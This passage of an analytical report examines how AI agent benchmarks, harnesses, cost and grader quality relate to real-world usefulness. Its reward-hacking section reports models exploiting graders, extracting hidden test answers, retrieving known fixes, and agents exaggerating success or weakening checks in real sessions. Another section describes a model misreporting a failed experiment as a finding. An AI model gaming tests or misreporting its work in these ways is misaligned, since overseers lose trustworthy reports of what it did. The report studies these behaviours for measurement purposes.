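Here C₁ might be reasoning and C₂ agentic skill, a₁ and a₂ are the benchmark's weights for them, and d reflects the benchmark's difficulty. Suppose a static test has weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and an agentic test has weights of 0.3 and 0.7. Model X scores 2 on reasoning and 0 on agentic skill, while model Y scores 1 and 2. Before subtracting difficulty, X leads on the static test by 1.8 to 1.1 and Y leads on the agentic test by 1.7 to 0.6, and an index with only one axis could not reproduce both results.

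An analyst who fits two abilities to benchmark scores could replace them with their sum and their difference, adjust the weights, and predict exactly the same scores. The scores alone therefore can't show that one of the abilities is "agentic skill". The analyst has to add assumptions, such as that no ability ever lowers a score, and then name each ability after the benchmarks that depend on it most.

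Sparse data make this problem worse. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is only about a fifth of the possible combinations and an average of seven scores per model. Seven scores are enough to estimate one ability fairly well but very few for estimating three or four, especially if most of them come from similar tests.

Results on individual questions provide much more information than one total per benchmark. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, uses these results in BenchMIRT, which estimates the abilities most closely associated with getting each question or task right. For agentic benchmarks, this method could separate tasks that mainly require hard reasoning from tasks that mainly require searching, record-keeping or recovery from errors.

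### Which hypothesis the findings support

The different-scales hypothesis explains most of the evidence, though models also specialise to some extent. So far, the case is weak for a distinct agentic skill, as opposed to skill at software engineering or computer use.

| Finding | Hypothesis it supports | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Median rank correlation of 0.73 | General ability or different scales | Wide range of release dates, and no agentic category |
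| One large component | General ability or different scales | Developers may train many separate skills at once |
| A small second component | Separate skill, weakly | Borderline size, and perhaps one company's training choices |
| Astra and Fable 5.1 swap places in software engineering | Separate skills, though not clearly an agentic one | Small difference, and subject is mixed up with format |
| The index predicts the logarithm of the time horizon | Different scales | Release dates, and agentic benchmarks inside the index |

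General capability is also a limited guide to usefulness. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the two models at the top of the index in November 2026 both fell short of Epoch's standard for an employee.

A matched experiment could distinguish between the hypotheses much better than more correlations could. Researchers would write static and agentic versions of the same problems in several subjects, then use one harness to test models released within a few months of each other. If a general ability drives performance on both versions, the same models should lead on both. If the scales differ, the leaders should stay the same, but the gaps between models should grow as the agentic tasks get longer. If agentic skill is a separate ability, some models should rank higher on the agentic version than on the static one, regardless of subject.

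## How much of a gain belongs to the model

METR's time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index both assign a number to a model, but every agentic score depends on the harness and budget as well as the model. Developers can raise the score by training the model further. They can also raise it without changing the model, by allowing more computation per attempt, improving the harness, or running several agents together.

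### Reinforcement learning on long tasks

Reinforcement learning is probably the main way developers have taught models to handle long tasks. In a simple version of a common method, the model attempts one task eight times, and a program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. If two attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25, so each pass is 0.75 above average and each failure is 0.25 below it. Training then makes the actions in passing attempts more likely and those in failing attempts less likely, in proportion to how far each reward is from the average. Nobody has to show the model how to search a project or recover from a failed command, because habits that lead to passes become more common.

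The model learns nothing from a task if all eight attempts have the same result, because no attempt is then above or below average. If q is the chance that one attempt succeeds, a group of n attempts contains both passes and failures with probability:

1 − q^n − (1 − q)^n

An agent with 99% step accuracy that never repairs an error completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time. At that rate, about 97% of its groups of eight attempts are useful for training. On a 500-step task, it succeeds less than 1% of the time, and about 5% of groups are useful. Each attempt also takes longer, so the developer spends more per attempt and gets less information from it.

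A single pass or fail also shows little about which actions mattered. If an agent makes one fatal mistake in 300 steps, training discourages the other 299 steps too. Training also reinforces the sensible steps when they occur in passing attempts, so these errors tend to cancel, but this takes a lot of data. Chen and colleagues found this problem across research on agents, and report that researchers increasingly score intermediate steps in response. They warn that training and testing may come to rely on the same assumptions about what counts as progress. If those assumptions are wrong, agents could score better without becoming more useful.

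### Computation, harnesses and teams

Extra computation lets a model compare plans before it acts and check its work afterwards, but it doesn't always help. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a 2025 project led by researchers at Princeton University, ran nine models on nine benchmarks and found that higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most of its comparisons.

A harness controls what the model reads and when an attempt ends. Summaries and saved notes preserve information when the context window fills, retries let the agent try again after a failure, and verification can stop it from finishing with a false report of success. But OpenAI says a summary can leave out why an earlier fix failed. In Codex, GPT-6 Astra can therefore keep notes across context windows and search the earlier windows for details the notes omit.

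Several agents can divide the work, try different approaches or check one another, as the HAWK agents did. Dividing the work saves time only on the parts that can run in parallel. If 80% of a ten-hour job can be split evenly among eight agents, the job takes three hours, two of them for the part that can't be split. A team also uses more computation, so a comparison with a single agent is fair only if both can use the same total amount.

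These changes are hard to test separately because one product often combines several of them. Ma and colleagues' system uses separate copies of the model to manage, carry out and check the work, so it improves the harness, runs several agents and uses more computation at once.

### Games without instructions

The clearest natural experiment comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games that the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The model receives a text version of each frame and chooses an action, without being told the rules or the goal. It has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. Under ARC Prize's testing policy, it cannot run code by default.

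The score depends on how many actions the agent needs. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the agent finishes in a actions, its score for that level is:

(h / a)²

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. A low score can therefore mean that the agent failed most levels, or that it finished them but took far more actions than the baseline. The baseline at launch was demanding because it came from the second-best first-time player. This helps explain why OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score only 48%.

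When Push to Talk, a publication about video games, described the benchmark, no model from a major laboratory had reached 1%. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%. Claude Opus 5 then scored 30.2% and solved five games that no model had solved before. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize credited Opus 5's stronger logical reasoning. All of these scores came from ARC Prize's standard harness, a minimal interface that is the same for every company's models.

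ARC Prize has slightly changed the standard harness. It announced in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score* that it had reworded the default prompt to invite models to carry notes from turn to turn. Some of the improvement since March may come from this change.

The most recent models have scores from two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* introduced the second, which uses each company's features for managing context. The figures for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, and the standard score for Claude Fable 5.2, come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

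| Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 |

Fable's 97.7% comes from ARC Prize's *Results*. It is probably an adapted score, because the same list gives Argon's adapted score. Mowshowitz had put Fable's standard score at 79% in November, slightly below Faisal's figure.

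Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by about 11 points in the standard harness but trails it by about two in the adapted one. The four leading models are within three points of each other in the adapted harness, so its scores now barely separate them.

### What the adapted harness changes

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the two changes in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol's low score puzzled the company's staff. The standard harness, it explains, discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, while the adapted harness keeps it. Suppose the model works out on turn 40 that a blue block opens a door. Under the standard harness, on turn 41 it can still see its past moves and any brief notes it wrote, but not the reasoning behind them. Unless it noted what the block does, it has to work that out again.

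The other change affects long games. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the standard harness deleted the oldest messages, including the model's early observations. The adapted harness used compaction instead.

On the 25 public games, these two settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output tokens to about a sixth. The scoring rule probably magnifies the gain. A model that keeps forgetting the rules has to explore again, and if this triples its actions on a level, its score for that level falls by a factor of nine.

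OpenAI argues that the adapted harness gives the more realistic score. It trains its models with their reasoning retained and runs them the same way in ChatGPT and Codex, so the standard harness tests them under conditions that OpenAI's customers rarely encounter. It also says that the changes to the harness do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3.

The Decoder reports that ARC Prize replied that a standard approach without any company's own settings keeps comparisons fair. If each company supplies its own memory system, a higher score may reflect better summarising software. Outsiders can read the notes in the standard harness but not the reasoning that the adapted harness preserves. ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with the notes alone.

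But even a shared interface may favor some models over others. The same report in The Decoder describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had used an older connection to OpenAI's models that lacked features already available for Claude. A harness that deletes reasoning also hurts a model trained with its reasoning kept more than it hurts one that learned to write everything down.

The adapted score is more useful for choosing a product and the standard score for comparing models, so readers need to know which one they are looking at. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra made this hard to tell, because its table put Astra's adapted score of 99.9% beside standard scores of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5, and explained the difference only in a footnote. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels.

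### Swapping models and harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 compares only two harnesses on one kind of task. The computer-use benchmark WeaveBench has results for two models in four harnesses each. Ma and colleagues reproduce the share of tasks that each combination passed.

| Harness | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 41.2% | 14.9% |
| Codex CLI (OpenAI) | 13.2% | 35.1% |
| OpenClaw | 35.1% | 33.3% |
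| Hermes Agent | 28.1% | 31.6% |

Each model did best in its own company's harness and by far the worst in the rival's. Someone who tested both only in Claude Code would conclude that Opus 4.7 was nearly three times as good, and testing only in Codex CLI would lead to almost the reverse conclusion. Averaged over the four harnesses, the models are nearly equal, at 29.4% and 28.7%. With 114 tasks, the margin of error on each score is up to about nine points, so the small differences in OpenClaw and Hermes Agent could be due to chance, but the differences in Claude Code and Codex CLI are far too large for that.

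Training probably explains much of this pattern. A model trained with one set of tools learns when to use them and what their error messages mean, but may handle unfamiliar tools badly. Technical incompatibilities between a model and a rival developer's harness could also contribute.

In the same data, the pass rate in OpenClaw rose with each successive model, from 1.8% for GPT-5.1-codex to 6.1% for GPT-5.2-codex, 18.4% for GPT-5.3-codex, 22.8% for GPT-5.4 and 33.3% for GPT-5.5. Changing the model while keeping the harness fixed added 31.5 points. Changing the harness moved GPT-5.5's score by up to 20 points and Opus 4.7's by up to 28, so on this benchmark the model and the harness had effects of similar size.

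Estimates of how much a better harness adds to a fixed model vary widely. Ma and colleagues compared Claude Code alone with their own harness running on top of it. For Qwen 3.7-Plus, their harness added 28.9 points on WeaveBench but only 7.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 (from 69.7% to 77.2%). On OSWorld 2.0, it raised the share of workflows the model fully completed from 2.8% to 8.3%. Claude Opus 4.7 improved from 20.0% to 34.3% on a subset of OSWorld 2.0, a gain of only about five tasks.

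METR found a much smaller gain from changing the harness. In early 2026 it ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and neither had a clearly longer time horizon than in METR's own simpler harnesses. This result is compatible with Ma and colleagues' if the gain comes from adding a feature that the existing harness lacks. METR's harnesses already let agents run commands and read the results, so a commercial product had little to add on self-contained programming tasks. Ma and colleagues added independent checking and a verified record of progress, which Claude Code alone did not provide in the same form. Their harness also made extra calls to the model, so the additional computation may account for some of the gain.

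### Why the model has no unique share

Suppose a company replaces both its model and its harness, and tests all four combinations on the same tasks.

| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 30% |
| New model | 35% | 65% |

The new model alone adds 15 points and the new harness alone adds 10. Together they add 45, 20 more than the sum. This could happen if the new harness lets the agent keep notes. The old model would write poor notes, so it would benefit little from the new harness. The new model would write good ones, but would have nowhere to keep them in the old harness.

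The model's share of the 45 points depends on the order in which we make the changes. If we change the model first, it adds 15 points, or a third of the total. If we change the harness first, the model then raises the score from 30% to 65%, which is 35 points, or 78% of the total. Both calculations are correct. An analyst could average them and credit the model with 25 points and the harness with 20, but that is only a convention for dividing the 20 points that require both changes, and the test scores can't confirm that it is the right one.

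A small part of the extra gain comes from adding percentage points instead of multiplying odds. The new model multiplies the odds of success by 2.15, and the new harness multiplies them by 1.71. If these effects were independent, the combination would score 48%, which is 3 points above the 45% we get by adding points. The remaining 17 points come from how well the new model and the new harness work together.

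The same method can be applied to OpenAI's headline result on ARC-AGI-3, where the score rose 92.1 points, from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol in the standard harness to 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra in the adapted one. Changing the model first adds 54.9 points, or 60% of the total. To change the harness first, we need Sol's adapted score on the same games. The nearest substitute is its 38.3% on the public games, which would leave 61.6 points, or 67%, for the model. Most of the gain belongs to the model in either order. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* was right that the comparison mixed two harnesses, but its title overstates the harness's share of the gain.

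### Will better models need less of a harness?

Chen and colleagues consider the harness the main limit in many cases, though they list separating the model's ability from the harness's contribution among the field's most important unsolved measurement problems. Results on ARC-AGI-3 give some support to their view of the harness. The developers of Strands Agents, an open-source harness, report that Opus 5 scored 99.95% with their software, compared with 30.2% in the standard harness. They measured the higher score themselves, and it may cover different games, so the gap is only a rough indication of the harness's effect.

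Much smaller models have also done well with enough supporting software. ARC Prize (2026) gave its first milestone prize for ARC-AGI-3 to Tufa Labs, whose small open model played by writing and running Python. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another system, which ran an open model for nine hours on a single graphics card and scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. The agent tested its ideas with short bursts of actions, then saved confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts in files that it kept across context windows. Frieder credits many complementary choices, including compressing the model and some reinforcement learning, and says no single component explains the score.

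The opposite view is that elaborate harnesses compensate for weaknesses that better models won't have. Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% on ARC-AGI-3 with only the standard harness, more than twice what GPT-5.6 Sol scored with the adapted one a few months earlier. Similarly, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the workflows in OSWorld 2.0 with a simple harness, while Qwen 3.7-Plus completed 8.3% with the much more elaborate one that Ma and colleagues built.

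Strong models also build some of their own support. In the standard harness, Astra invented a compact notation for its notes, with entries such as "retract10 to2" for a planned move. ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets the model execute code. For the maze game, Astra wrote programs to find routes, handle combat, predict the patrols, and check its predictions against the screen. An engineer might once have built such tools into the harness.

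People disagree partly because they have different features in mind. Instructions to plan ahead, split up a task or check the result can become unnecessary once a model does these things unprompted. Access to files, tools and past observations is different, because even a very skilled model can't read what the software has deleted. But good notes can make up for much of the loss, and Fable 5.2 gained only about 16 points from the adapted harness. Any model that starts at 81% has little room to improve, so the small gain does not show that memory features are losing their value. Testing both harnesses on a harder benchmark would be more informative.

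### Success and cost

An apparent gain from a better harness could just come from extra spending. We can rule this out on ARC-AGI-3 because ARC Prize published the cost of running GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapted score | Standard cost (nearest $100) | Adapted cost (nearest $100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
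| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Every run in the adapted harness scored higher and cost less than every run in the standard one. When runs in both harnesses solved the same game at the same effort, the adapted runs used 49% fewer tokens. Astra did better with its reasoning preserved and no extra reasoning effort than it did at maximum effort without preserved reasoning.

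More reasoning effort per turn generally made the whole run cheaper, presumably because a model that reasons more wastes fewer actions. In the standard harness, the maximum effort setting scored 45 points higher than the low setting and cost about $12,000 less. The 35.2% score with no extra reasoning doesn't fit this pattern, but it may be due to chance, since ARC Prize runs each setting only once.

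Models have not been tested on equal budgets. ARC Prize's testing policy limits a run to $10,000, but all 12 Astra runs cost more than that. Opus 4.8 had slightly exceeded the limit when it scored 1.5%, and ARC Prize responded by planning a maximum cost per game. Anyone comparing models on this benchmark should therefore check what each run cost.

Astra's best run cost about $340 for each of the 55 games in the test set. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. But at maximum effort in the adapted harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, so it learned the games faster than most people.

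When tasks are graded pass or fail, the average cost of a success is the cost per attempt divided by the success rate. Li and colleagues estimated that Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 cost $397 per task with GPT-6 Astra and $68 with GPT-5.6 Sol, which comes to about $825 and $163 per pass. Astra passed only five more of the 77 tasks than Sol, so its additional cost was about $5,100 for each additional pass.

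Five attempts by Sol cost less than one by Astra. Repeated attempts by Sol would probably be better value if its failures were mostly bad luck and a program could check the results, but if the tasks were beyond Sol's ability, they would only add cost.

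## Whether agentic scores carry over to real work

Cost per success is meaningful only if the agent actually completed the tasks counted as successes. A grader can pass bad work or reject good work, and an agent can obtain an answer without doing the task. Even a correct score may not predict how well an agent will do a job with vague instructions or results that are hard to check quickly. Better tests can fix faulty scores, but researchers have to study actual work to find out how well correct scores predict performance on it.

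### Faulty tasks and graders

In 2025, Zhu and colleagues published the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a set of requirements for tests of agents. Its main requirements are that an agent should be able to solve a task only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure, and that the grader should pass an attempt only if the agent has done the task. The customer-service benchmark τ-bench fell short of these requirements. In some of its airline tasks, the customer asks for something the policy forbids, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks.

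Coding benchmarks have a different problem, because their builders assemble them from records of people working together. OpenAI points out that maintainers and contributors often discuss a change at length, so the original report, the accepted code and the tests may not form a self-contained task. Contributors write tests for one particular change, and those tests can reject a different change that works equally well. Suppose a maintainer's fix adds a function called `parse_date`, the tests call it by that name, and the bug report never mentions the name. An agent that writes an identical function called `read_date` will fail.

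Epoch AI once estimated that 5% to 10% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, or 25 to 50 tasks, were flawed. OpenAI's 2026 audit put the number with serious flaws at about 82. OpenAI adds that such flaws have recently become easier to detect, so older benchmarks that nobody has re-examined may have more of them than their builders believe.

Tests that are too strict lower scores and tests that are too weak raise them, but these errors don't necessarily cancel out when we compare models. An agent that has memorised the maintainers' fix from its training data will use the function name the tests require, while an agent that solves the problem independently may use a different name and fail. Faulty tasks can therefore favour a model that was trained on the answers.

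### Leaked solutions and reward hacking

An agent can also look up the answer during the test. Rogero (2026) reviews the evidence in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI. In one audit it covers, the code editor company Cursor used a model to check 731 trajectories by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. The auditing model classified 63% of the successful ones as retrieving a known solution instead of working one out.

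If the same share applied to the 69.2% that Anthropic published for Opus 4.8, the model would have solved only about 26% of the tasks by itself. This estimate is pessimistic because the model could probably have solved some of the tasks whose answers it looked up, the auditor may have misread some runs, and Anthropic may have made retrieval harder in its own tests. A programmer who finds an existing fix should usually use it. But a new bug has no published fix, so a company can learn little about how the agent will handle one from a score that depends on retrieval.

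Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the grader instead of doing the task as intended. Rogero describes two cases that METR reported in June 2026. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. Sol cheated on METR's time-horizon tasks more often than any other public model METR had run in the same harness, and METR did not consider the results a robust measure of Sol's abilities.

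METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. An automated digest of it, URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), reports that 16% of successes on hard tasks involved cheating. At that rate, an agent that appeared to succeed on half of these tasks would have succeeded legitimately on 42%. METR reviews runs for reward hacking before it publishes a time horizon, but many benchmarks report the grader's score without such a review.

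The rate of cheating varies enormously between tasks. According to Rogero, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents recreate a program without seeing its code. Many attempts to cheat fail. Telling the agent not to cheat may not help much. In a 2025 METR test, the agent cheated in 80% of runs both with the original prompt and with one that said not to cheat. It cheated in 95% of runs when the prompt asked it to use only the methods the task's designer had probably intended.

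Studies disagree about whether stronger models cheat more. Cursor found that they generally do, except for OpenAI's GPT models. ImpossibleBench, a benchmark of coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating, found the same pattern except in Claude models. SpecBench, another benchmark, found that stronger models cheat less. If cheating becomes more common as models improve, rising scores exaggerate how fast agents are getting better. If the cheating rate stays constant, scores are too high but the trend is about right.

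Agents also cheat outside tests. The research group Transluce studied records of real coding sessions and found that agents often exaggerated their success or weakened the checks on their work. Rogero reports that nearly 2% of the sessions included a severe case. Cheating on a benchmark is therefore both a source of error in the score and evidence of a real weakness. A benchmark that detects cheating and counts it as a failure is probably a better guide to real work than one that removes every opportunity to cheat.

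### Code that passes but would not be merged

An agent can pass a fair test without cheating and still produce work that people don't want. In a study published in March 2026, METR asked four active maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 changes written by five models. Most of the changes had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each change (accept it into the project) without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

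The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68% of them. Reviewers evidently disagree with one another, or change their minds, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%. A model whose changes would be merged for 34% of tasks gets an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. On average, a model's adjusted score was 24 percentage points below its test score.

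Some of the rejected changes did not fix the reported problem, and others broke something else. Many worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Claude Opus 4 would have had barely more changes merged than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its changes fell short on code quality where the earlier model's had failed the tests. A programmer can fix poor code quality much more quickly than a failed test, so the merge rate understated the improvement.

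METR does not interpret the gap as a fixed limit on what the models can do. Each agent had one attempt, while a human contributor normally gets comments and submits a revised version. Better instructions about style might also have helped the agents. However, METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which made the changes easier to approve.

The study's models date from 2024 and 2025, but newer models show a similar gap. For example, Claude Fable 5's score on Senior SWE-Bench falls by more than a third when grading includes code quality.

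### Messy tasks and tasks that need judgment

Automatic grading also limits the kinds of task a benchmark can include. In their 2025 paper on time horizons, Kwa and colleagues tried to measure this by listing 16 "messiness" factors that make real work harder than a typical test. Examples include a situation that changes while the agent works, a limited resource it can use up, the need to coordinate with others in real time, and mistakes it cannot undo. A task's messiness score is the number of these factors it has.

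METR's longer tasks averaged 3.2 out of 16 points for messiness, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones. This is useful evidence about moderately messy tasks, but the suite had no tasks messy enough to establish that the same trend holds at 12 points.

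A very long task can be quite clean. METR (2026) reports that agents can complete MirrorCode tasks that would take people weeks. In these tasks, the agent can run the original program at any time and compare its output with that of the agent's own version, so it always has a clear way to measure its progress.

For the November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks without such a check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers judged none of the tests useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

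Both tasks lack quick, clear feedback. A model can run a draft program and see an error message, but it cannot run a draft test design to find out whether an expert will consider it worthwhile. Someone might need weeks of trials to learn that a plausible design measures the wrong thing. The second task requires little tool use, which suggests that some of the difficulty lies in judgment and would remain with a better harness.

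On test design, Newsroom America also reports that recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were clearly below it. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that none of the designs was useful, unless a design can meet METR's bar without being good enough for its staff to use. Either way, the models improved considerably in one year on a task with no automatic grader.

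### Office tasks at Epoch AI

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks such as designing graphics, analysing data and planning research projects. The agent has to find the relevant context and use the appropriate tools, as an employee would. Graders check its work against a rubric, a list of the standards Epoch would apply to a human colleague. A score of 100% means Epoch would be willing to automate the task.

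In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or sent back the models' work on every task if a person had submitted it, so the score does not mean that the models could do 65% of the work. The rubric items they met may also have been the easier ones. For example, models were good at suggesting promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could carry out.

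One of Astra's mistakes shows why partly correct work can take a lot of effort to check. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, it set the limit on their output so low that 22% of the runs could not return any answer. Astra completed the experiment but misunderstood the results, and presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A reader who saw only the final report could easily have believed it.

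Fable 5.1 had trouble with a task that depended on taste. After receiving many examples of Epoch's graphics, it produced a chart with far too much information, while an Epoch designer given the same task produced a simple one. In general, models did better on well-defined work such as coding than on work where they had to infer a standard from examples.

Epoch now partly automates one task in its daily work, making basic charts, and has removed it from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable chart on its first try. Removing the task is sensible, but it makes the average score harder to interpret over time. If evaluators drop each task once models master it, the average can stay near 65% while agents take over more of the job.

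None of the six models that Hong tested in November met the standard for an employee. Epoch does unusual office work, and its researchers know a lot about AI, so they may be better than most employers at writing instructions and noticing mistakes.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI has much more data, because its researchers hand tasks to agents all day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimated that, of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, its agents completed 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) describes the agents as able to watch tests but less able to write core code.

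These numbers come from requests by people who wanted the results, so they are better evidence about real work than any benchmark, but they are harder to interpret as a trend. An earlier report in the series, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), explains that OpenAI used an AI agent to classify each task as a success or failure and left out those with uncertain outcomes. That excludes many of the tasks where success is hardest to judge. If models do worst on those, the published rates are too high for research work as a whole.

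The mix of tasks also changed. Between January and August, researchers increased their use of agents in every category, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring, which agents do especially well. Suppose researchers delegate only monitoring, where agents succeed 79% of the time, and serving code, where they succeed 25% of the time. If monitoring grows from a tenth of the tasks to half, the average success rate rises from 30% to 52%, even though the agents haven't improved at either task.

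This effect probably does not explain the whole rise. In the same example, the average could not fall below 25%, even if researchers delegated only serving code, but the real figure for March was 23%. Unless a large share of the March tasks were in a category with an even lower success rate, the agents must have improved on at least part of the work. Researchers may also have started to delegate harder tasks as they came to trust the agents, which would hide some of the improvement.

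More computation may account for some of the rise. The median researcher's AI use, at list prices, rose from just over $600 a day in mid-August to $2,400 a day by October. Some of the extra use went to more tasks, but some may have gone to more reasoning or to running several agents on the same task.

"Without help" matters here because the September report found that over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what agents wrote. OpenAI's researchers still decide what to work on and which results to pursue, so even a 100% success rate on delegated tasks would not mean that agents could do the researchers' jobs.

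### Freelance projects and professional documents

Two 2025 benchmarks that try to measure economically useful work across many occupations gave very different impressions. The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, contains 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields. Evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work in place of the professional's. According to a reader's reply to Hong and colleagues, the best agent in 2025 met that standard in 2.5% of projects and GPT-5 in 1.7%. The agents' work fell below professional quality in 45.6% of failures and was incomplete or malformed in 35.7%.

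OpenAI's GDPval uses tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or preparing a spreadsheet. Experts compare the model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. When OpenAI released the benchmark in September 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. By December 2025, GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9%.

Much of the difference comes from what the tasks require. GDPval gives the model a precise request and the relevant files, and usually asks for a document. The freelance projects include work such as animation, architecture and video editing, which can take days and need specialist software. The standards also differ, because a model's document can be rated better than a professional's even if both need corrections, but a client can't use a video file that won't open.

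Neither set of 2025 figures describes current agents. Agents were still improving on the Remote Labor Index in November 2026, as Mowshowitz found with Claude Fable 5.2.

A benchmark's choice of occupations can also affect its results. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) criticises GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy, and argues that a benchmark of the best models should focus on the few fields where AI's effects are concentrated. The paper's own benchmark has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law, finance and biology, and leaves out government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall despite doing badly in software engineering.

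This is a reasonable way to compare leading models, but it can't estimate how much of all work agents could do. A benchmark that concentrates on the fields where AI is most valuable will probably overestimate that share, and one that weights every occupation by size may miss a large change in a small but important field such as AI research.

### People working with agents

All of these measures test whether an agent can finish a task alone, but most people still work with agents and correct them as they go. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that tested this collaboration. METR randomly assigned people to use either Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, or Claude Fable 5, from June. Everyone had eight hours of active working time for the same task, which was to make a fine-tuning script run as fast as possible.

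People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. METR assigned the models at random, so the result avoids a common problem with data from ordinary use, where more skilled people may choose the better model. Everyone also worked on the same task, so the speed-up can't come from a change in the mix of tasks, which might explain the result at OpenAI.

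The pilot had only one task, and its outcome was very easy to measure because anyone can time a script. Both the person and the agent could see at once whether a change helped, so the pilot probably shows the benefit of a better model under favourable conditions. The 1.8 also comes from comparing two AI models, so it does not measure how much faster people are with AI than without it. In early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers took longer to finish their tasks when they could use the AI tools of the time.

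Making a task 1.8 times as fast doesn't necessarily make the whole project 1.8 times as fast. If the task is half of the work and the other half takes as long as before, the project becomes only about 1.3 times as fast. OpenAI similarly says that in its own research, the steps agents do worst will take up more of the researchers' time and increasingly determine how fast the work goes.

### A lag or a lasting limit

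Everyone in this debate accepts that agents do worse on real work than on benchmarks, but they disagree about whether the gap will last. Optimists think performance on real work follows the same trend with a delay, so agents will reach any given level on it some months or years after they reach that level on benchmarks. Pessimists think agents will improve much more slowly, or eventually stall, wherever success is hard to check.

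Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that the gap between benchmark results and real work is huge and growing. He estimates that the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time is about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. METR's trend would predict lengths 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google with the same models. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implies.

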